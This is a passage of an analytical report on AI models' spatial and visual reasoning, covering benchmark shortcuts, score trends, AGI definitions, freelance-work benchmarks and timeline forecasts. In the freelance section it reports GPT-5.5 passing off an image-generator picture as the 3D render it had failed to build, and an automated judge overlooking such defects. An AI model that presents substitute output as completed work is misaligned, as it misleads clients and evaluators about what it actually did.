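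| MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The cleaned scores probably understate the models' visual ability. With five options, three models guessing independently would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, so luck alone could account for many of the removed questions. The filter also keeps questions on which a model's habitual guess is wrong, and the model may repeat that guess when it has the picture. This would explain how GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA with the images, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

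They also report that, in every case, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts for the cleaning step contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32%) and gained about 37 points with them. The main finding still holds for most other model-benchmark pairs.

Naming the dataset in the prompt raised the models' accuracy without images, which suggests that they had learned patterns from published questions or seen some of the test. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. Scores without images therefore depend on the prompt, including GPT-6 Astra's 6.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where testers had told the model not to guess. But even if a different prompt doubled that score, it would still be far below the 53.6% Astra reached with the images.

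Blank images are also easy to detect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a harder case, in which the model gets a real image of the right kind but not the one the question asks about. After being trained to decline, the model no longer invented answers for blank images, but it still invented some for wrong images and began refusing some questions that came with the correct image.

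### Shortcuts in a spatial test

A blind control shows what a model can already answer without visual input, but not what it could learn to answer from regularities in the test. On VSI-Bench, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is two. On CV-Bench, which also tests spatial relations, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 depth questions. A model can also estimate the size of a dishwasher without seeing the room, because dishwashers are all about the same size.

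In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), some of whom had helped build VSI-Bench, measured how much such regularities can raise a model's score. They trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on four fifths of the test's questions and answers and scored it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with each fifth held out in turn, so that every question was scored. Training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video.

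The same procedure gained almost nothing on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge with images, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. The models seem to answer these questions from what they already know, so rebalancing the answers would not help.

The researchers removed the 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions that had the most predictable answers. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on the full and reduced versions, before and after training it on 10,000 similar questions about other scenes.

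| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original test, with / without video | Shortened test, with / without video |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 / 25.9 | 31.3 / 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 / 44.7 | 48.7 / 32.0 |

On the original test, training raised the score by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who reported only the 20.4-point gain would appear to have made a large advance in spatial reasoning. On the shortened test, the gains were 17.4 and 11.7 points, so more of the improvement depended on seeing the video. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the trained model's scores with and without video.

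The shortened test still contains shortcuts, since training raised the blind score on it by 11.7 points. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. SenseNova-SI's gain of almost 27 points on VSI-Bench needs a similar check before anyone credits all of it to better spatial judgement.

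Familiar scenes can raise a score in much the same way. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on photographs but 51.1% on Sophon's coloured points.

### When a score is too low

Other features of a test hide some of a model's ability. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* gives no partial credit, so if a question requires three facts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it would pass only 51% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. The choice of grader matters less. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra gave scores only 2.4 points lower on average than Claude Opus 5 did.

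How a model receives a video can matter more. Gemini models received the files directly, but most of the others got up to 500 still frames, taken at two per second and shrunk to 768 pixels on the longer side. The longest clip lasts 28 minutes, so 500 frames would be about 3.4 seconds apart. GLM-5.3 Flash accepts only 60 frames and would get one every 28 seconds. A model may therefore miss a brief cue that falls between frames. When the researchers raised the number of frames from 10 to 500, Astra's score on the video questions rose by 17.9 points.

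Ambiguous questions lower both human and model scores, so a model score of 60% would be close to human performance on SpatiaLab's free-answer questions but far below it on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

### Which people set the standard

The size of the gap between models and people depends on which people the testers choose for comparison. On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored far below adults and six-year-olds but slightly above three-year-olds.

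A model can outscore experts on a visual test without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat radiologists, who had to find the answers in the images, by more than 10% on average, because it had learned which answers were likely. Outscoring experts on a flawed test is therefore weak evidence that a model can see what they see.

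Paid annotators suit *Humanity's Sixth Sense* because any attentive adult should be able to answer its questions. Twenty people are enough to show a gap of almost 40 points, but not to describe how ability varies across the population. The human baseline for 4MT-VLM, which tests whether a model can recognise a landscape from a new side, is weaker because it comes from one observer. Its 80 trials measure that person's accuracy to within about 8 points, but not how much another person's would differ. The human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 is also based on a small sample of 12 apartments.

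### From one model generation to the next

Measuring how fast scores rise requires a fixed test and comparable models. The table gives scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, in percent, and on Blueprint-Bench 2. "By" before a month means that results published that month included the model, which may have been released earlier. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Date in 2026 | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
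|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 23.5 | 0.145 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.5 | 0.304 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 44.6 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 30.0 | 0.336 |
| GPT-6 Sol | By October | 31.2 | 0.369 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | By October | 46.6 | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 53.6 | 0.497 |

The Claude Opus series is the clearest case of rapid improvement. Its score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* rose by 14.1 points in about two months, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The uncertainty in that gain is about 5 points either way if the two scores' margins of error are independent, so chance cannot explain it. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain it, because the test came out in October, after both models. However, the photographs and clips came from the public web and may have been in the training data.

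In the Sol series, the score rose by 1.2 points from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, well within the margin of error, and then by 15.4 points from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1. Anyone who measured only the first step would have concluded that progress had stopped.

GPT-6 Astra scores 23.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra is OpenAI's flagship and Sol is a lower tier. Within the same generation, GPT-6 Astra scores 22.4 points higher than GPT-6 Sol, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from moving up a tier. Customers can now buy the better model, but the gain does not show how much OpenAI's methods improved between generations. GPT-6.1 Sol is better evidence of that, because it closed about two thirds of the gap to GPT-6 Astra while staying in the lower tier.

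Other series also improve unevenly, so comparing one pair of models on one test is a poor way to estimate the rate of improvement. Gemini Flash scored 32.6% in version 3.5, 31.9% in 3.6, 39.8% in 3.7 and 41.6% in 3.8. GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (21.0% against 21.6%) but higher on Blueprint-Bench 2 (0.312 against 0.226). Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower on floor plans than Opus 4.7 (0.145 against 0.245).

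### The line through the floor-plan scores

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a new record on Blueprint-Bench 2 and gets a gain of 0.04 a month. The line accounts for 85% of the variation in those scores. GPT-5.5 led with 0.362 when the test came out in May, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 0.586 by late October. That rise of 0.224 in about five and a half months also works out to about 0.04 a month.

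If the straight line is extended, it reaches a perfect score of 1 in a little over ten months and then passes it, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve can also fit the two scores, so they can't be used to choose between the curves. One such curve assumes that the odds, *s*/(1 − *s*) for a score *s*, grow by a constant factor each month. The odds rose about 2.5 times between May and October, from 0.57 to 1.42. Ten months after the October score, this curve gives 0.88, while the straight line gives 0.99.

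Andon Labs sets every score below the random baseline to zero, so a model that improved from far below the baseline to just below it would show no gain. The best attainable score is unknown, because a perfect plan requires details that the photographs may not show, such as a door behind a cupboard. People scored 0.586, but they may have lost points because of drawing and scoring conventions, so the limit could be higher.

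The fit also includes only record-setting models, so the line describes the best available system rather than the typical one. Of the 34 models on the leaderboard in late October, 30 scored below 0.42. The slope depends on a few companies' release schedules. A developer could make it much steeper by training on floor plans, or flatten it by turning to other work.

### How the pace compares with text and code

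Percentages on different tests have no common scale, so a gain of 10 points in vision cannot be set against 10 points in mathematics. The research organisation METR uses a unit that applies to more than one field, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this "time horizon" from existing benchmarks. The chance *P* of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

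$$P=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where *h* is the model's time horizon, *c* is the chance of guessing correctly and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only overall scores, it assumed β = 0.6. Each doubling of a task's length then divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
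| Computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about video | No meaningful estimate | – |

METR put computer use about two years behind the leading group. This is consistent with its time horizon being 50 times shorter, which is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. If both horizons keep doubling at the same rate, computer use will improve quickly but remain about two years behind, with a horizon still 50 times shorter.

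It is less clear how much of this delay comes from vision. METR calls the category "visual computer use", but only one of its two benchmarks, OSWorld, gives models screenshots. The other, WebArena, gives them the structure of the web page as text. Models' horizons were also short on WebArena, so something other than vision must also contribute to the delay, perhaps long sequences of actions.

OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR suggests that poor tools are the cause, but a model that knows which button to press and clicks beside it has made a spatial error.

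The OSWorld estimate is also uncertain because METR lacked success rates for individual tasks. The tasks are short, taking people a median of about 112 seconds according to Epoch AI. It reports that people completed around 73% of them at a time when the best systems completed just over 40%. A system at "human level" on OSWorld would therefore still fail more than a quarter of the tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, still shows computer use below the human level at the end of 2025, when AI had passed that level on several other benchmarks.

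METR (2026) updates the estimates for software, giving a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. METR's updates do not repeat the comparison with vision. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and reports similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields. The faster recent pace in software therefore cannot be assumed for visual tasks.

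Time horizons also suit many visual tasks badly, because how long a person needs for a task has little to do with how difficult models find it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so length made only a modest difference. Taken literally, these scores would give the model a horizon of many hours of video. Yet far newer models fail to judge whether a car fits into a gap, which takes a person seconds.

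### Whether vision improves along with everything else

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from 2025, examines how far one overall ability accounts for models' scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of that variation. All its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

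The second component separated benchmarks that the first had grouped together. Its weights were positive for the office-work test The Agent Company (0.42) and for OSWorld (0.35), and negative for the video-understanding test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual physics test VPCT (−0.28) and FrontierMath's hardest problems (−0.26). Claude models scored highest on this component and GPT-5 lowest, which explains the title. Claude models of that period were relatively good at carrying out tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

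This is limited evidence for a separate visual ability, because the second component was only borderline significant and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores. OSWorld requires reading screenshots but falls on the opposite side of the component from the other two visual tests. The component may reflect Anthropic's priorities at the time more than a division between vision and language.

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the first component. One underlying ability may raise every score, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Spatial skills should improve as models improve in general if the first explanation is right, but developers have to train them deliberately if the second is. SenseNova-SI's spatial training did not carry over to SpaceCast-Bench, which fits the second explanation better.

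In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. It warns that comparing models from different years inflates these correlations, because a much newer model does better at almost everything.

The two visual tests above can be compared over a shorter period. Seventeen models have scores on both *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and Blueprint-Bench 2, counting Gemini 4 Argon's 55.4% from Scale Labs, and the models' rankings on the two tests correlate at about 0.88. The tests have little in common except that both require interpreting pictures, so both probably depend on some shared ability. That ability could still be general capability, since the stronger models on this list are also stronger at text.

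A model's vision can fall far behind, as Claude Opus 4.6's did on BabyVision. Among newer models, Claude's weakness is mostly in video. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 51.3% on still images, close to GPT-6 Astra's 55.6%, but only 36.5% on video, where Astra scored 51.1%.

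## From spatial limits to timelines for general capability

General capability is the ability to do most tasks that people can do. Forecasters usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument that weak spatial and physical reasoning will delay it rests on three claims:

1. Models fall well short of people at spatial and physical tasks.
2. Present methods will not close this gap soon.
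3. General capability requires these skills, and a system cannot work around the lack of them.

If all three claims are true, general capability will come later than the trends in text and code suggest. The gap is real on most tests. People lead the best models by almost 40 points on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, although Gemini 4 Carbon ties with people on the floor plans of Blueprint-Bench 2. The claims about present methods and about what general capability requires are much less certain.

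### What the definitions require

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They divide these tasks into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

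One of the ten abilities is visual processing, which has four parts:

| Part | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4 | 2 |
| Generating images and video | 3 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Spatial scanning (searching a complex picture quickly) | 1 | 0 |

A model with GPT-5's four points for vision and full marks for everything else would score 94. A model that lacked only visual reasoning and spatial scanning would score 97. Spatial weakness would lower a real model's score somewhat more, because the framework also tests spatial navigation under working memory. The framework doesn't count motor skills or touch.

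A total score lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a score can mislead, because a mind, like an engine, is limited by its weakest parts. They call the abilities of current systems "jagged". The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the same word for systems that do well at some hard tasks but fail at some easier ones.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) limits how far strengths can offset weaknesses, which lowers GPT-5's overall score to about 24%. One way to do this is to replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

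$$\text{average}=\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n}{n},\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\sqrt[n]{x_1 x_2\cdots x_n}$$

GPT-5 earned 50%, 67%, 0% and 0% of the points for the four parts of visual processing. The ordinary average of these scores is 29%, but the geometric mean is zero. GPT-5 also got no points for storing long-term memories, so vision is not the main reason for its low overall score. The choice of formula matters for the argument about delay because, under a geometric mean, a system with no visual reasoning could never count as general, however good it was at everything else.

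The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only mainly non-physical occupations, which excludes plumbers but includes architects and graphic designers. In each occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could still meet the definition if it failed at an architect's occasional site sketch, but not if it failed at the drawings that take up much of the job.

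*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets a test that does require robotic assembly. Given suitable hardware and written instructions, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent. It must also score highly on academic questions and programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to tell it apart from people. The forecasting site Manifold also lists the full criteria, in a copy of the question under the same title.

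The judges can send images, so they could exploit spatial errors. GPT-6 Astra's answer about whether a diver could see the fish he was swimming away from would have been a strong clue. The criteria also require a single, unified system. Google pairs a planning model with a separate model for motor commands, and it is unclear whether that would qualify.

But the question requires only one successful assembly, and a credible statement from the developers that their system could meet all the criteria would also settle it. Metaculus could therefore declare that general AI has arrived before any robot has built the car in public.

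The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require visual ability, so a model could meet it and still be unable to read a floor plan.

### Whether present methods will close the gap

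*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports Yann LeCun's view that AI may need more fundamental advances before it can understand how the physical world behaves. His JEPA and Fei-Fei Li's persistent 3D worlds are two attempts at such an advance. Gary Marcus wrote in 2020 that systems like GPT-2 had "no real sense of time, or place, or causality", and he called for investment in different approaches.

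Several results for much newer models support these doubts. Spatial training did not prepare SenseNova-SI for questions about moved furniture or teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell clockwise from counterclockwise. Even with tools, models still mistook overlap in a picture for alignment in space. If these failures had the same cause as the ones that training has fixed, they should have shrunk too.

Khoja and Hiscott reply that ordinary engineering will probably be enough for vision. They distinguish such engineering from a "standard breakthrough", like the first reasoning models of 2024, and from a shift as large as the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Of the gaps they examine, they think only continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, needs a breakthrough.

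Part of their evidence is the pace of improvement. On a subset of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning from Apple, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, while GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%, so the gap shrank from 45 points to 18. The GPT-5 result comes from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

They also argue that the remaining trouble with visual puzzles is mostly in perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text. Enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic also made performance much worse.

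These results fit Liu's finding that Gemini 3.8 Flash could solve large grids from a correct list of connections but not from the image. But they do not apply to every spatial task, since GPT-5's errors on SpinBench's side views came mostly from reasoning.

The case that ordinary engineering will fix these limits is weakest for intuitive physics. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible, and in October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect improvement because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. That is reasonable, but the scores at that point gave it little support.

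Even if LeCun is right that present methods won't be enough, general capability won't necessarily be delayed, because new methods, such as his or Li's, could arrive in time. The case for later dates therefore also needs evidence that a replacement will take many years to find or put into use. The test results don't provide this evidence, because they measure only existing systems.

### The bet on image generators

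In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet on a similar question. DALL-E 2 often mixed up the parts of a complicated scene, and Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the model made these errors because it lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving them would be as hard as building general AI. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* why he took the other side.

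Alexander's main evidence was that a newer version of GPT-3 could answer many of Marcus's earlier examples. Of the nine prompts Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's weaknesses, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks them. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts to check that OpenAI had not just patched the published ones.

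One of the remaining errors was about location. In the prompt, someone had left their keys in a pub and gone home, and the model had to say where the keys were now. It answered that they were in the person's purse. Alexander blamed the wording, and the model answered correctly when he asked directly.

The bet covered five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. To win, Alexander needed a generator to get at least three of the five scenes right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory in September 2022 with pictures from Google's Imagen, which had drawn robots instead of people. Readers objected that the pictures had details wrong, and he withdrew the claim. He claimed victory again in 2025 with pictures from ChatGPT.

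The outcome counts against Vitor's prediction, since ChatGPT could compose these scenes while models still failed many tests of spatial reasoning. A generator can evidently put a key in a raven's beak without being close to general capability. But the improvement took almost three years, not the few months Alexander had first expected. The successful generator also differed in design from DALL-E 2, so the result doesn't show that size alone was responsible.

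Alexander's track record is also limited evidence. He chose failures that critics had published, which are often easy to check and fix. He conceded that Marcus might still be right about a deeper deficit, because an improved chatbot can stop making a particular mistake without becoming intelligent. Marcus has kept finding new errors, such as the tandem with its derailleur inside the wheel.

The history of these predictions is a good reason to distrust any claim that a specific error will persist, but a weaker guide to when the last important errors will disappear. Fixing nine errors out of ten may be enough to win a bet, but the tenth could still make a robot or an architect's assistant unusable.

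### What freelance projects require

Paid work offers a more direct test of whether an AI system can do without spatial skills. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of real freelance jobs, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. That averages about 25 hours per project.

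Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The table gives results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, with the number of projects each percentage implies.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
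| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The best system completed 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025, so the record rose more than sixfold by July 2026.

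Some of that rise comes from changes to the test setup. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, rather than the default $50, because its prices are higher. The older models would probably have done better with the same support.

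A client would not have accepted Fable 5's work on any of the Center's three sample projects, which were an engagement ring, a bathroom redesign and an animated advertisement. The ring had to be redesigned for a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. For the bathroom, the model received a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and had to produce a new plan with dimensions, along with realistic pictures of the redesigned room. Newer models drew more accurate plans than older ones.

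GPT-5.5's 3D model for the bathroom task was a malformed block without textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and presented that as the render. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. The picture might satisfy a client who only wants to see a style, but nobody could use it to check whether the bath fits.

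Better workarounds are possible. The agents have OpenSCAD, a program that builds solid shapes from code, so a model can place each part by its coordinates instead of judging its position by eye. This works better for a bracket with known dimensions than for a room the model has to measure from photographs. GPT-6 Astra ran into the same limit when it used its own maps to plan paths across furnished rooms.

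Visual weakness also makes it harder to notice bad work. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. With this judge, GPT-5.5's automation rate was 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluation, and Opus 4.8's was 18.8%, more than twice the rate from human evaluation. To catch the false bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and current agents are poor at using 3D software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers could still use it to compare them.

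The low automation rates do not prove that weak spatial reasoning is the cause, because the projects also require audio work, taste and the ability to operate professional software. A model that puts crude prongs on a ring may have misjudged the shape or just produced the easiest one. Comparing automation rates for written, coded and visual projects with similar budgets would help separate the causes.

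On these projects, models' success rate did not fall as the time a professional needed increased. Models failed at transcribing music and testing real-time games even when a professional could do the work quickly, yet they finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a professional a long time. A forecast that extends METR's time horizons for software to all remote work would miss this unevenness.

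A high score would not be conclusive either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, visit the site and deal with changes during construction. The index is therefore evidence that some valuable remote work requires spatial skill, but it cannot show what share of all remote work does.

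### If AI research is automated first

The argument for later dates assumes that people will have to solve the vision problem at roughly the present pace. An opposing argument rejects this assumption:

1. AI research consists mostly of reading, writing and programming.
2. Models can therefore automate most of it while their vision is still weak.
3. Automated research will speed up progress in every part of AI, including vision.
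4. So spatial limits will delay general capability only a little, or not at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that "Recursive AI", their term for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, could arrive before or after AGI. Clark treats scores on KernelBench-Mega, a programming benchmark, as a sign of how well AI systems can build themselves. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements of coding ability to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, with no separate condition for vision.

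However, coding is only part of research. A company meets the automated-coder definition as long as losing the AI would hurt it more than losing its human engineers, so its staff could still be choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Experiments also take computing power and time, and better code can reduce the amount needed but not eliminate it.

Research on vision may need visual judgement. A program can track most training runs from a table of numbers, but someone has to notice that a generated bicycle has its brake in the wrong place. If an automated researcher overlooks such errors, it may reward the wrong behaviour in the next model. The judge that overrated GPT-5.5 overlooked such errors, and GPT-5.4 missed the visible defects in more than half of AutoFigure's faulty diagrams.

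Software can supply the correct answers to some spatial tasks without visual perception. SpaceCast-Bench calculates them from 3D scans, and an automated researcher could create millions of training questions the same way. This method works well for directions and distances, but it is much harder to apply to questions such as whether a client would accept a ring or what caused a pile of debris.

Hardware also limits what AI can do in physical work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, annual output would pass one million in 2028. Robots could eventually help build more robots and collect training data, but Epoch AI expects this to matter only once many capable robots are in use. Its projections assume that human engineers and managers run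 the expansion, so more advanced AI might speed it up.

The hardware problem affects some definitions much more than others. Metaculus requires only one successful assembly, which needs one robot, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires no robots. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which would take a very large number of robots.

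A simple formula shows how these objections affect the delay. Suppose that closing the spatial gap would take *T* years at the present pace and that automated research begins after *a* years. From then on, it makes part of the remaining work *k* times faster, but a share *h* of that work, such as collecting data with robots, keeps its old speed. The total time is then

$$t=a+(T-a)\left(h+\frac{1-h}{k}\right)$$

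The table uses *T* = 10 and *a* = 2. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Speed-up *k* | Share that stays slow *h* | Years until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 7.6 |

A fast automated researcher cuts the delay by more than half if little of the work depends on the physical world. If half of the work does, or if the speed-up is small, most of the delay remains. Nobody has measured *k* or *h* for spatial reasoning, so the opposing argument shows only that the delay could be short.

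The argument is most convincing for skills that researchers can train and test inside a computer, such as tracing lines in a diagram or answering questions about a scanned room. A larger share of the work probably stays slow when the skill is handling unfamiliar objects, because a robot may have to try many grips before it learns one.

### Current forecasts

The table lists forecasts by the event they predict.

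| Who made the forecast | Event | When they made it | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Adam Khoja | Score above 95 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues | October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system, including robotic assembly | Late October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
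| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both of the Institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group gave a median probability of 80%. Including the chance that it doesn't would move the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving to the late 2050s, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

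Metaculus users expect a system that can assemble a model car about two decades before the Institute's experts expect one that only has to do non-physical work. If physical skills were the main source of disagreement, the definitions that require them would have the latest dates. The difference probably comes mainly from who is forecasting and how strict the other conditions are. Outperforming top professionals in every desk job, at a limited cost, is much harder than passing four tests once.

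80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers organisation, warns that each group of forecasters has its own bias. It suggests that Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI. AI researchers know the technology but have been too pessimistic. In 2022 they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

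Forecast dates for general AI have mostly moved closer. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was June 2033. A year later it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from March 2028 to October 2036. Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project later shortened its timelines slightly again. During the same period, models improved on many visual tests but stayed far behind people on ordinary photographs.

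Khoja and Hiscott come closest to naming spatial limits as a reason for delay, calling visual processing and continual learning the largest remaining challenges. But they expect ordinary engineering to solve the visual part, so Khoja still puts the chance of a score above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers later reposted their essay, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in these dates.

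His threshold also allows for some spatial weakness, so his forecast could come true while models still fail at some tasks that most adults find easy.

80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict in one respect because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities. On this view, the robotics requirement may push the Metaculus date back, and a system useful for remote work or scientific research could arrive earlier. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters change their minds, avoids the issue by counting only "purely cognitive labor".

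The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey does not report the answers. A sceptical essay, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists learning from video among six problems that it says researchers must solve before AGI. It gives no date, arguing that progress in basic science is hard to predict. None of these forecasters gives a later date chiefly because of spatial limits.
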